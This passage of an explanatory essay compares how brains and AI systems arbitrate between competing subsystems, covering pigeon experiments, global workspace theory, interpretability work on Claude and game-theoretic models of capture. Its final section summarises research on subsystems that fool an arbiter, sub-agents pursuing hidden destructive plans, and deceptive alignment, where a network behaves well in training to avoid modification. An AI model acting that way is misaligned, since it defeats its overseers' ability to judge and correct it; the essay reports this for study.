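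It is also unclear whether people in these experiments gave control to the right system. Kim and colleagues simulated a learner that only planned and one that only used habit, and the planner made better choices in all four conditions. So people shifted towards the system that chose worse when destinations were random. The researchers suggest that planning takes effort and that people fall back on habit when the extra gain is too small to justify the effort. That may well be sensible, but nobody can be sure without knowing how much gain would justify it.

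*Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* reports a similar bias in monkeys with damage to the lower striatum. They favoured learning which action was rewarded over learning which object was rewarded, and they also responded faster. Learning about objects may take more effort. Changing a single parameter in the study's model could account for the bias without assuming that the damage had impaired arbitration.

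Not everyone arbitrates by reliability. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested 126 people online, then another 493 in a second study. Participants had to learn which of two tokens was more likely to give a reward, either from their own results or by watching a better-informed player. On average, they relied more on a source when its recent evidence had been consistent. But a model with shifting reliabilities best described only some participants. Others kept a fixed mixture of the two sources, used just one, or followed rules unrelated to the task. Overall, participants chose the better token only 58% of the time in the first study and 60% in the second.

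### Pigeons that lose food by pecking

The wrong controller wins more clearly when a Pavlovian reaction competes with learning from consequences. If a small disc, called a key, lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons begin to peck it even though the food would come anyway. In 1969 Williams and Williams changed the rule so that any peck at the lit key cancelled the food for that trial. Most of the birds kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a substantial amount of food.

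One explanation is that the expectation of food triggers the peck, whatever the peck leads to. *Maintenance of Keypecking in Pigeons* (1973) describes a test of this idea in which one key colour signalled food, another signalled an electric shock, and a peck would prevent either. The pigeons pecked on food trials, so they got no food, and did not peck on shock trials, so they got the shock. A bird that learned only from consequences should have done the reverse.

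Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, put the conflict into an equation. In their model, the probability that the pigeon withholds its peck is

*p* = *σ*(*μ*((1 − *ω*)(*qN* − *qG*) − *ωv*))

The learned values *qN* and *qG* are the amounts of food the bird expects from withholding ("no go") and from pecking ("go"). The average amount it expects when the key lights up, whatever it does, is *v*. The Pavlovian reaction has weight *ω*, between 0 and 1, and learning from consequences has weight 1 − *ω*. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability, with *σ*(0) equal to one half, and *μ* sets how strongly a difference in support influences the choice.

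The equation gives the bird's long-run behaviour. Withholding always brings one unit of food and pecking brings none, so after enough trials *qN* approaches 1 and *qG* approaches 0. The bird eats only on trials when it withholds, so its average food per trial, *v*, approaches *p*. Substituting these values gives

*p* = *σ*(*μ*(1 − *ω* − *ωp*))

At *ω* = 2/3, the expression inside the inner brackets is 1/3 − 2*p*/3, which is zero when *p* = 1/2. Since *σ*(0) = 1/2, *p* = 1/2 is a solution for every value of *μ*. It is the only solution because the right-hand side falls as *p* rises. A bird with this weight therefore loses half of its food by pecking, however sharply it distinguishes between the options.

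Dayan and colleagues ran simulations with *μ* at 5. The bird ended up withholding on nearly every trial when *ω* was 0.2, but on only about 40% when *ω* was 0.8. Solving the equation gives 95% and 38%, so the bird with *ω* at 0.8 loses about three-fifths of the food it could have had. With no Pavlovian influence, it would have withheld on more than 99% of trials.

Raising *μ* makes the competition more decisive, which makes this second bird do worse. The share of trials on which it withholds falls towards (1 − 0.8)/0.8, or 25%. For the bird with *ω* at 0.2, the share rises towards 100%. Whether a more decisive competition helps or hurts depends on whether the weights favour the better action.

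The model also explains why pecking declines without stopping. When the bird withholds a peck and gets food, *v* rises and strengthens the Pavlovian bid to peck. When it pecks and gets no food, *v* falls and the bid weakens. This is capture, because the reaction with lower worth can gain strength from food that the bird got by not pecking.

Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, point out that some pigeons do learn to hold back, and that a later study by Sanabria and colleagues found much less persistent pecking than Williams and Williams had. In the Williams and Williams experiment a peck switched the light off, whereas in the later study the light stayed on for a fixed time.

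Lesaint and colleagues propose that the birds differed too. They reproduced both results by giving some simulated pigeons a high weight for attraction to the cue and others a low one. Since they tuned the weights by hand to match the general pattern, this shows only that differences between birds could explain the conflict. Their model also reproduced a finding that birds unable to stop pecking could redirect their pecks to another lit key, where pecking did no harm.

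### Where the Pavlovian weight comes from

Similar misbehaviour occurs without lit keys. Breland and Breland, who trained animals to perform, reported in 1961 that some learned to drop an object into a chute for food but later became unable to let go of it. The trainers wanted the object in the chute and the animal needed the food, so the winning reaction was neither aligned nor highest in worth. Hershberger found that chicks could not learn to run away from food when they had to do so to reach it. Lesaint and colleagues also cite work by Guitart-Masip and colleagues in which many people had trouble learning to hold still for a reward.

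Dayan and colleagues simulated a longer version of the conflict in a small maze. Food lay behind a fence, and a light that had come to predict food shone elsewhere. The simulated animal headed for the food when *ω* was low and went to the light from almost anywhere in the maze when *ω* was high. At intermediate values, the outcome depended on where it started. They compare this with Köhler's observations of dogs facing a curved fence with food behind it. Dogs released far from the fence ran around it, but those released close to it ran straight at the food and failed to reach it.

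It is tempting to describe such failures as a conflict between long-term and short-term goals, like a dieter's plan losing to a cream bun. Dayan and colleagues disagree. In Daw and colleagues' theory, planning and habit serve the same goal and differ only in the information they bring to it, so reliability is a sensible basis for choosing between them. The Pavlovian system need not have a different goal either. In the pigeon model it responds to the same food, but it has only a few fixed actions to offer, mostly approach and withdrawal. Approach looks short-sighted because it takes the animal towards whatever is within reach. (They don't think this explains all impatience, since people also undervalue the future in purely mental tasks with nothing to approach.)

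They suggest that evolution largely set *ω*, and probably set it high. Approaching signs of food must have helped most of a pigeon's ancestors, and food that disappears when a bird pecks at it must have been rare. So a high weight could have worked best on average and still make the bird lose food in this experiment. Unlike a reliability measure based on the bird's own errors, an inherited weight would not adjust to the new rule.

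Dayan and colleagues leave open whether *ω* can also change within a lifetime, as evidence accumulates about how well Pavlovian reactions work. They suggest that what people call willpower may be a process that lowers *ω* when a reaction is doing harm.

Dayan and colleagues' account could explain why the Brelands' animals got worse with practice. While planning is in control, the animal foresees that holding on to the object means no food, which may make the Pavlovian reaction easier to suppress. Once habit takes over, stored values compete directly with that reaction. The researchers proposed testing this by damaging the brain areas that support habit, which should reduce the misbehaviour if the account is right.

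### Addiction as an inflated bid

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, describes a way for a learned bid to keep rising when worth does not. Once an animal fully expects an ordinary reward, the prediction error disappears, but drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine chemically. Redish's model therefore adds a component, *D*, that no expectation can cancel. For a single action, a simplified version of the rule is

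*V* ← *V* + *α* × max(*r* − *V* + *D*, *D*)

Suppose the real reward *r* is 10, *α* is 0.2 and *D* is 5. Without *D*, the stored value levels off at 10. With *D*, every use of the drug adds at least 1, so after a hundred uses the value is above 100 although the reward is still 10. Any arbiter that compares stored values will choose the drug over things that are worth more to the person.

The model predicts that a drug that always causes a prediction error will prevent blocking, a well-known effect in animal learning. If a light already predicts food perfectly and an experimenter adds a tone, the animal normally learns little about the tone, because the food no longer causes a prediction error. If the drug replaces the food, the tone should gain value too.

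Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in rats and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. This contradicts the simple form of the model, in which the error never disappears. Jaffe and colleagues (2014), in *The absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders*, found a more mixed result with nicotine, since blocking failed in the rats that responded most strongly. An error that expectation can't cancel might therefore contribute to addiction in some animals or with some drugs, but it doesn't explain addiction in general.

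O'Doherty and colleagues mention another proposal, that addiction can arise from habits that persist after their results stop being beneficial. Addiction would then be more like the overtrained rat's lever pressing. A value learned from earlier use would keep controlling behavior after the drug had lost its worth, even if that value did not grow without limit.

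## What gets into a global workspace?

Planning, habit and Pavlovian reactions compete to control action, whereas in global workspace theory, representations compete to become available to most of the brain. A global workspace is a shared channel of limited capacity whose contents many subsystems can use at once. When one representation, such as the sight of a face, enters the workspace, its rivals stay inside the circuits that produced them. The winning representation doesn't move muscles itself, but it can influence almost every subsystem that does.

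The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain that it starts from the idea that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement. These work quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation. That suits routine work, but a new task may require several of them to share results. The workspace selects one piece of information for a while and broadcasts it to all the processors. Because those for speech receive it too, people can usually report what is in their workspace. Theorists call this conscious access, meaning only that the information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action.

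Dehaene and Naccache, working with the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, proposed that the channel consists of neurons with long connections across the cortex. These neurons are most common in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and the higher areas of the temporal cortex.

### Ignition and the bottleneck

On this account, every stimulus starts a wave of activity in specialised circuits. If the stimulus is too weak, the wave dies away there. If it crosses a threshold, after about a quarter of a second the activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads to the prefrontal cortex and many other areas. It also strengthens the circuits that first detected the stimulus. This jump, called ignition, is close to all-or-none. When researchers repeatedly show the same stimulus at the threshold, brain responses fall into two groups, strong and weak, with few in between.

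The workspace also has limited capacity, and in humans the theory allows it to hold only one representation at a time. People concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk past, and when two tasks arrive in quick succession, the response to the second can be hundreds of milliseconds late.

*Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* summarises how workspace theorists explain these failures. On their account, a stimulus must enter the workspace before it can produce any non-routine response, so the workspace becomes a bottleneck.

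What enters a global workspace depends mainly on signal strength, attention and current goals. A loud bang enters because its signal is strong. People counting basketball passes in a video can miss a person in a gorilla suit because their attention is elsewhere. Current goals direct attention and determine which information a non-routine task needs. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* adds that the workspace receives input from systems that assign value.

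None of these is a measure of accuracy. Dehaene and Naccache mention that visual illusions can distort what people see and report without distorting their movements. In one illusion, a disc among small discs looks larger than an identical disc among large ones, yet a hand reaching for it may open to roughly the right width. In that case, an inaccurate representation enters the workspace, while a more accurate one guides the hand without entering the workspace.

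The philosopher Daniel Dennett described conscious contents as those with "clout", or "fame in the brain". A representation's fame depends on how many other processes it influences, so a false representation can be famous. Global workspace theory also includes self-monitoring, by which the brain detects its own errors and estimates what it knows. A representation doesn't have to be accurate to enter the workspace, though self-monitoring may correct it afterward.

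### A test in 256 people

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested workspace theory against a rival, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a network's power to influence itself and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither collected and analysed the data. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

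The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. They watched for two targets, such as one face and one object, which made the other categories irrelevant to the task. The team scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which shows where activity occurs but is slow to register changes, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which tracks the timing of activity. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

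The workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what a person saw. It also predicted a brief ignition there 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared and another after the picture vanished, because the blank screen would be the new content. Finally, it predicted that the prefrontal cortex would briefly synchronise with the areas specialised for the picture's category.

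The first prediction held only in part. A classifier could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time using electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, compared with more than 95% using electrodes at the back of the brain. But the researchers found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object was shown. They also couldn't tell which way a face was turned from the prefrontal electrodes or MRI scans. Magnetoencephalography identified the direction with 35% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and this small effect may have leaked in from other regions.

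The second prediction had less support. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses at appearance and disappearance. The analysis could detect such pairs, since it found them at ten electrodes in visual areas. A later exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with both responses, but they came too early. The synchrony measure chosen in advance did not support the theory, but a second, exploratory measure did. A central prediction of the rival theory, lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, also failed.

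*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a reply defending the theory, points out that the experiment confirmed ignition when a picture first appeared, even if the picture was irrelevant to the task. It also objects that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment could not compare conscious with non-conscious processing, which is the theory's main subject.

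The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why there was no second ignition when the picture disappeared. What the person sees plainly changes at that point, and the workspace should register the change. The design also limits what the experiment can show about which information wins access. Each picture appeared alone at the centre of gaze, without a strong competitor, so the experiment tested where information goes after it enters the workspace more than how it gets in. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes another test of both theories, in monkeys and mice.

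### Reading unspoken words in a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar structure in Claude, the company's family of language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that people can put into words what they consciously access. They looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later.

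Claude processes text through a series of layers, each of which reads and updates a vector (a long list of numbers) at every position in the text. After the last layer, a fixed table, *W*, converts this vector into a score for every token (a word or part of a word). The Jacobian lens estimates what the vector at an earlier layer would contribute to those scores.

The researchers first take the vector *h*(*t*) at some middle layer and position *t*, and calculate how a tiny change in it would alter the final vector *f*(*t*′) at the same position or any later one. The table of all these effects is a Jacobian. They then average the Jacobians over many positions in a thousand varied texts:

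*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read a vector *h*, they multiply it by *J*, rescale the result and apply the model's table *W*, which produces a ranked list of tokens. Averaging is crucial because a vector might promote a word in any one text for some accidental reason, and the average keeps the effects that hold across contexts.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies *W* directly. This works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents information in a different form. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two methods on a small open Gemma model with 34 layers. For a text about "the animal that spins webs", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared with the logit lens only after layer 26.

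The lens also assigns each token a direction in the space of possible vectors. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these directions can account for. In Claude, the J-space carries meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. The last few layers mostly represent the next token to write. The lens can miss ideas that have no single-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readouts.

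### Swapping one concept for another

A word on a list might reflect a calculation without taking part in it. To test whether it does take part, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a vector lay along each of two concept directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. In a made-up example, a vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

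When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

One entry can also serve several operations, as broadcasting requires. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude answered four questions about France with Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan after the same swap of France for China. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the matching answer 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. Swaps between countries almost always worked, while swaps between numbers never worked at normal strength. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly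 present in the J-space, so the model may have been using another representation of it.

Most of what Claude represents lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength.

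In another experiment, researchers replaced Spanish with French in the channel while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. Claude therefore had correct information about the language and used it for writing, while the false entry controlled its answers to questions.

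The researchers inserted that error themselves, so the result doesn't show how often false contents enter without intervention. It does show that the circuits answering the questions didn't reliably check the entry against the text. Unlike a wrong winner in the basal ganglia, which produces a wrong action, a wrong entry in a workspace can cause errors in every process that relies on it.

### Does anything compete to get in?

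Task demands affect what enters the workspace. When Claude continues a text with lines of equal width, it tracks the number of characters in each line, but the count does not appear in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the count, it did appear, and swapping it changed Claude's answer. Current goals play a similar role in the human theory.

A concept can also enter the workspace just by being mentioned. The team named an unrelated concept in the instructions and had Claude copy a sentence about a painting. Naming the concept put it in the J-space on most trials, nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, though describing it as irrelevant reduced its presence. But presence in the J-space is not enough to control behaviour, so mentioning something does not guarantee influence. In the Spanish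 experiment, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space during every task, and swapping it affected only some of them.

Ambiguous inputs provide the closest thing to a contest between two contents. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", the researchers filled the last place with a numerical blend of two country names:

(1 − *α*) × country B + *α* × country A

The experiment used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, with *α* raised from 0 to 1. In early layers, the model's activity followed the blend, so a slightly larger share of country A produced slightly more A-like activity. From about the layer where the J-space begins to carry content, activity instead stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

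At the most ambiguous setting, activity in individual trials usually settled near one country or the other, and did so earlier inside the J-space than outside it. The blend for a given pair was the same in every trial, so the surrounding sentence must have determined which country the activity settled near. Neither country was the right answer, because the input was a mixture, so settling on one reading doesn't show that it is correct.

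This looks like ignition, but activity outside the J-space also became sharply divided a little later. Gurnee and colleagues note that Janiak and colleagues had earlier found similar abrupt boundaries in the middle layers of language models. The effect could be a general property of those layers rather than a mechanism that controls what enters a workspace.

### How much fits at once?

Gurnee and colleagues estimated capacity by rebuilding each activity vector from concept directions, adding them until the next one helped less than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 directions, which together explained no more than a tenth of the variance. These directions need not represent 25 separate ideas, since the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after the single word "shark".

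Lists of words gave a better measure. At any comma in a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words Claude had already read were present across all the workspace's layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were related, nearly all 80 words in the family appeared within the first few items, including words Claude had not yet reached. The J-space seems to have held the category, which made its members appear too.

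In these lists, relevance to the latest topic decided what stayed in the readout. After eight animals, a single colour word was enough to fill most of the readout with colours. Words persisted long after Claude had read them if the category stayed the same, so the change of topic, not just the passage of time, displaced the animals. Losing the channel may also limit a representation's influence less in Claude than in a brain, because Claude can look back at its representations of earlier text.

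The researchers then asked Claude to hold two things in mind while copying a sentence. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, hardly interfered with each other. Where one was present, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they were independent. A concept and the calculation 3² − 2 interfered much more. They appeared at the same word of the copied sentence only 9% of the time, against an expected 29%.

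Adding a second task disrupted the sum most. Its answer appeared prominently somewhere in the sentence on 95% of trials when the sum was the only task, and on 72% when Claude also had to think about a concept. Content that took several steps to compute was easier to disrupt than content that only had to be kept active. This is evidence of a limited resource, but it doesn't show whether the two tasks competed for entry to the workspace or for the circuits that do the computation.

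### What the comparison leaves open

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. They think Claude meets their criterion of global availability, since many processes can use the same representation, and they see early signs of self-monitoring. They are well placed to judge the comparison, but they also helped develop the theory it supports. Anthropic invited outside commentaries, and some of the experiments were responses to their questions.

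Dehaene and Naccache still regard ignition as not fully demonstrated. They had suggested showing a model a stimulus of gradually increasing strength, such as an image of rising contrast, to see whether its representation switches on suddenly. After the commentary's first draft, the Anthropic team added an experiment with blended countries that came close to this but varied the balance between two strong inputs. Dehaene and Naccache accept that it shows an all-or-none choice between readings. They remain unsure whether the model's capacity limits resemble those of people, who can usually keep three or four items in working memory.

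The two systems also differ in structure. On their theory, the brain's workspace has its own kind of neuron, while the J-space is a set of directions in units that also carry other information. Activity in the brain can circulate and sustain itself, but in Claude it passes through the layers once per token. Successive layers may do some of the work that circulation does in the brain, and Claude can also read back what it has written.

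The largest gap is in the evidence for separate competitors. Baars's theory begins with separate specialised processors, but Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separable ones supplying the J-space. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter it. The evidence shows that contents displace one another, but not that different subsystems compete to put them there. To show that, researchers would have to find two circuits that supply conflicting contents, strengthen one and see whether the other's content disappears. If one circuit were accurate and the other mistaken, the same experiment could test whether accuracy makes a representation more likely to enter the J-space.

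## When does being good at winning beat being right?

An accurate subsystem can lose nearly every contest even when its rivals don't systematically overbid. Suppose eleven subsystems compete under a winner-take-all rule. One is worth 1, and its bids have random errors with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 0.1. The other ten are worth 0.5 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. Every subsystem's bids equal its worth on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best subsystem loses about 97% of the time.

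The best subsystem bids close to 1, so a rival worth 0.5 needs an error above +0.5 to outbid it. Any one rival manages this about 31% of the time, so the best subsystem would win 69% of contests against a single rival and 48% against two. Against all ten, it wins only 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%, though small variations in its own bid raise this to nearly 3%. The highest of the ten rival bids averages about 2.04, four times what that rival is worth.

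Precision lowers the best subsystem's chance of winning. If its bids were as noisy as the others', it would win about 19% of the time, because it too would sometimes make a large error in its own favor. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an extreme case in which ten bidders have equal worth and one of them estimates that worth perfectly. That bidder wins only when the other nine all underestimate, which happens in about one contest in five hundred.

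The same thing happens in ordinary rankings. Arbuzov cites Wainer's finding that six of Pennsylvania's fifty top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3% of schools, about four times their share of all schools. A small school's average depends on few pupils, so luck moves it further up or down than a large school's.

### Disappointment and wrong winners

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are each worth 0, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With thirty options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to lukeprog's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

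Overestimating the winner is different from picking the wrong one. In Smith and Winkler's example, the chooser is disappointed but loses nothing, because all the options were equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, treats the two errors as separate problems and finds that they need different corrections. The eleven subsystems have both problems, since the winner's bid is usually far too high and the winner is usually one of the ten worse subsystems.

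Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the chooser already knew. In the simplest version, the arbiter starts from an expected worth *m* and moves only part of the way towards the bid:

adjusted bid = *m* + *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) × (bid − *m*)

Here *τ* is how widely worth varies between subsystems, and *σ* is the typical error in this subsystem's bids. Suppose the arbiter's starting estimate of worth is 0.6, give or take 0.2. The estimate moves 80% of the way towards a precise bid, so a bid of 1 becomes 0.92. It moves only about 4% of the way towards a noisy bid, so a bid of 2.04 becomes 0.66. With this adjustment, the best subsystem wins more than 99% of the time.

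The arbiter needs a separate noise estimate for each subsystem, though. If it used the same estimate for all eleven, it would shrink every bid in the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. This would reduce the disappointment, but the arbiter would still pick the wrong winner.

Waiting for more bids and averaging them can also help. The average of a hundred independent bids has a tenth of the error of a single bid, which would be enough for the best subsystem to win almost every time. But as with the faulty sensor in the basal ganglia example, averaging would not help against a rival whose bids were always 0.6 too high.

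### Raising a bid at a cost

None of the eleven subsystems could change its bid, so their contest is not a case of capture. *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access* (Drousiotis, Spirakis and Nikoletseas, 2026) models what happens when subsystems can raise their bids at a cost. The paper is about competition for a global workspace, but the mathematics applies to any arbiter that compares scores. In its example, a student is trying to solve a mathematics problem while worrying about an upsetting conversation. The problem may matter more for the task, but the worry is easier to amplify.

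In the model, each subsystem *i* has a worth *v*ᵢ and adds an effort *e*ᵢ, such as extra attention or repeated amplification of its signal. Its score, which serves as its bid, is

*s*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

The arbiter then draws a winner at random, with better chances for higher scores. The probability that subsystem *i* wins is

*σ*ᵢ = exp(*βs*ᵢ) / (exp(*βs*₁) + exp(*βs*₂) + … + exp(*βs*ₙ))

This rule is called a softmax. The number *β* sets how sharp the competition is. When *β* is close to zero, every subsystem has nearly the same chance of winning, and when it is very large, the rule is almost winner-take-all.

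A subsystem wins with probability *σ*ᵢ and receives a benefit *B*ᵢ if it does. Its effort *e*ᵢ reduces its payoff by *c*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) whether it wins or not, so its expected payoff is *σ*ᵢ*B*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ). Drousiotis and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts at which no subsystem could increase its payoff by changing only its own effort.

With two subsystems, one more small unit of effort raises the chance of winning by *βq* per unit, where *q* = *σ*₁*σ*₂. At equilibrium, each subsystem's effort has risen to the point where the next unit would cost as much as it brings in:

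marginal cost of *e*ᵢ = *βB*ᵢ*q*

The value of *q* is largest, at 1/4, when the contest is even. Suppose subsystem 1 has the higher worth. For subsystem 2 to capture control, its score has to overtake, and at the moment of overtaking the contest is even. So the test is how much more effort subsystem 2 would make than subsystem 1 when *q* is 1/4. Drousiotis and colleagues prove that it wins more than half the time at equilibrium if and only if

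*e*₂ − *e*₁ at *q* = 1/4 is greater than *v*₁ − *v*₂

Capture occurs when the subsystem that produces effort more easily can lead in effort by more than it trails in worth. The proof assumes that each extra unit of effort is harder to produce than the last, with the difficulty rising steeply enough that each subsystem has a single best level of effort. It also assumes that subsystem 2's lead in effort does not shrink as *q* grows.

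The criterion becomes a simple threshold if effort costs *γ*ᵢ*e*ᵢ²/2 and the benefit of winning equals the subsystem's worth. The marginal cost is then *γ*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, so the equilibrium effort is *βv*ᵢ*q*/*γ*ᵢ. Putting *q* = 1/4 into the criterion gives

(*β*/4) × (*v*₂/*γ*₂ − *v*₁/*γ*₁) > *v*₁ − *v*₂

and capture therefore occurs when *β* is above

*β*\* = 4(*v*₁ − *v*₂) / (*v*₂/*γ*₂ − *v*₁/*γ*₁)

If the bottom of this fraction is zero or negative, subsystem 2 has no real cost advantage and capture cannot occur at any sharpness.

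For example, suppose a better subsystem has *v*₁ = 1 and *γ*₁ = 1, and a worse one has *v*₂ = 0.8 and *γ*₂ = 0.5, which makes effort easier for it. The threshold is 4 × 0.2 / (2 − 1) = 0.8. At *β* = 0.8, the efforts are 0.2 and 0.4, both scores are 1.2, and each subsystem wins half the time. At *β* = 2, the efforts are about 0.47 and 0.93, the scores are about 1.47 and 1.73, and the worse subsystem wins about 63% of the time.

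Sharper competition makes each unit of effort more effective, so both subsystems exert more, and the one that can exert effort more easily adds more. This suggests that making the competition blunter would be an easy remedy. Drousiotis and colleagues describe access below the threshold as "value-tracking", but in this example it tracks value very weakly.

| Sharpness *β* | How often the better subsystem wins if neither makes any effort | How often it wins when both do |
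|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 37% |

Below the threshold, the better subsystem wins at most about 51% of the time, at *β* = 0.4. Making the competition less sharp therefore prevents capture mostly by making the outcome close to a coin toss. It works better to remove the worse subsystem's advantage by making effort as hard for it as for the better one. There would then be no capture at any sharpness, and at *β* = 2 the better subsystem would win about 64% of the time. Auctions and other rules meant to reward honest bids use the same idea of changing what a bid costs.

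The model is theoretical, and Drousiotis and colleagues do not fit it to data. It covers a single contest with fixed worths and costs, so it shows that capture is possible under certain conditions, but not how often brains or AI systems meet those conditions.

### A theorem about scores

Drousiotis and colleagues also prove that no rule for filling a single slot can have two seemingly desirable properties at once: the highest score always wins, and a tiny change in the scores makes only a tiny change in any candidate's chance of winning.

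The proof needs only two serious contenders, one with a score of 0 and the other with a score of *x*. If the highest score always wins, a tiny increase in *x* from just below zero to just above it raises the second contender's chance of winning from 0 to 1. Drousiotis and colleagues take this as a reason to study smooth rules such as the softmax, which are stable but sometimes let a lower score win.

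They call the first property "efficiency", but it concerns scores, which include effort. With the example's scores of 1.47 and 1.73, a perfectly efficient rule would give control to the worse subsystem every time. So the theorem doesn't show that stability requires accepting worse winners. If scores did equal worth, the sudden jump at a tie would hardly matter, because two nearly tied subsystems would be nearly equally good.

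### Subsystems that model the arbiter

In the contest model, effort raises a subsystem's score regardless of what the arbiter selects for. A more capable subsystem might represent how the arbiter judges it and produce whatever the arbiter will accept. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment, discusses this possibility.

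Demski and Garrabrant imagine an AI with one part that forms beliefs and another that chooses actions. The action-choosing part relies on the belief-forming part to find out how well it is doing. If the action-choosing part became much more capable than the other, it could improve its apparent results by corrupting the beliefs instead of by acting well. They ask how a system can get a part to do a task and not merely to "convince the wider system that I'm doing X".

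*Embedded Agency* (2019), their longer survey, gives a more drastic example, in which an AI that wants to save the world sets up a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money. The sub-agent might suggest plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more. The arbiter's opinion of a plan is the bid, so the sub-agent gains by finding plans that the arbiter misjudges.

Agents need specialised parts partly because large tasks have to be broken up. An agent that builds houses needs a part that works on stairs, and that part should pursue good stairs only in the context of houses. But if it had to pursue the entire goal of building houses, it would be a second house-builder and the task would be no simpler. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a design should not depend on its parts being about equally capable, or on the whole agent being able to outsmart them.

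Readers of the essay questioned how general the danger is. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that a subgoal can come with limits on time, on available actions or on unusual strategies. Someone writing a blog post wants it to be good but doesn't spend years perfecting every sentence. Another reader, nostalgebraist, argued that engineers already handle many mismatches between a component's target and the real goal by restricting what the component can output. If a program can only choose which items to show a user, not much can go wrong, even if it is extremely capable. Both replies work best when designers know which parts exist and what they can affect.

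Designers often don't know this, because training searches for programs that work, and nobody specifies their parts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens if training finds a network that is itself an optimizer, which it calls a mesa-optimizer. An optimizer, in the paper's sense, is a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, so it isn't an optimizer.

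Training selects networks by their results, so a network's internal objective only has to produce good results during training. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will score equally well. In a later maze with blue doors, only the first will still head for the door.

A worse case is deceptive alignment, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network behaving well in training because it predicts that training would otherwise change it. They say this requires the network to have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, to be able to model what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end.

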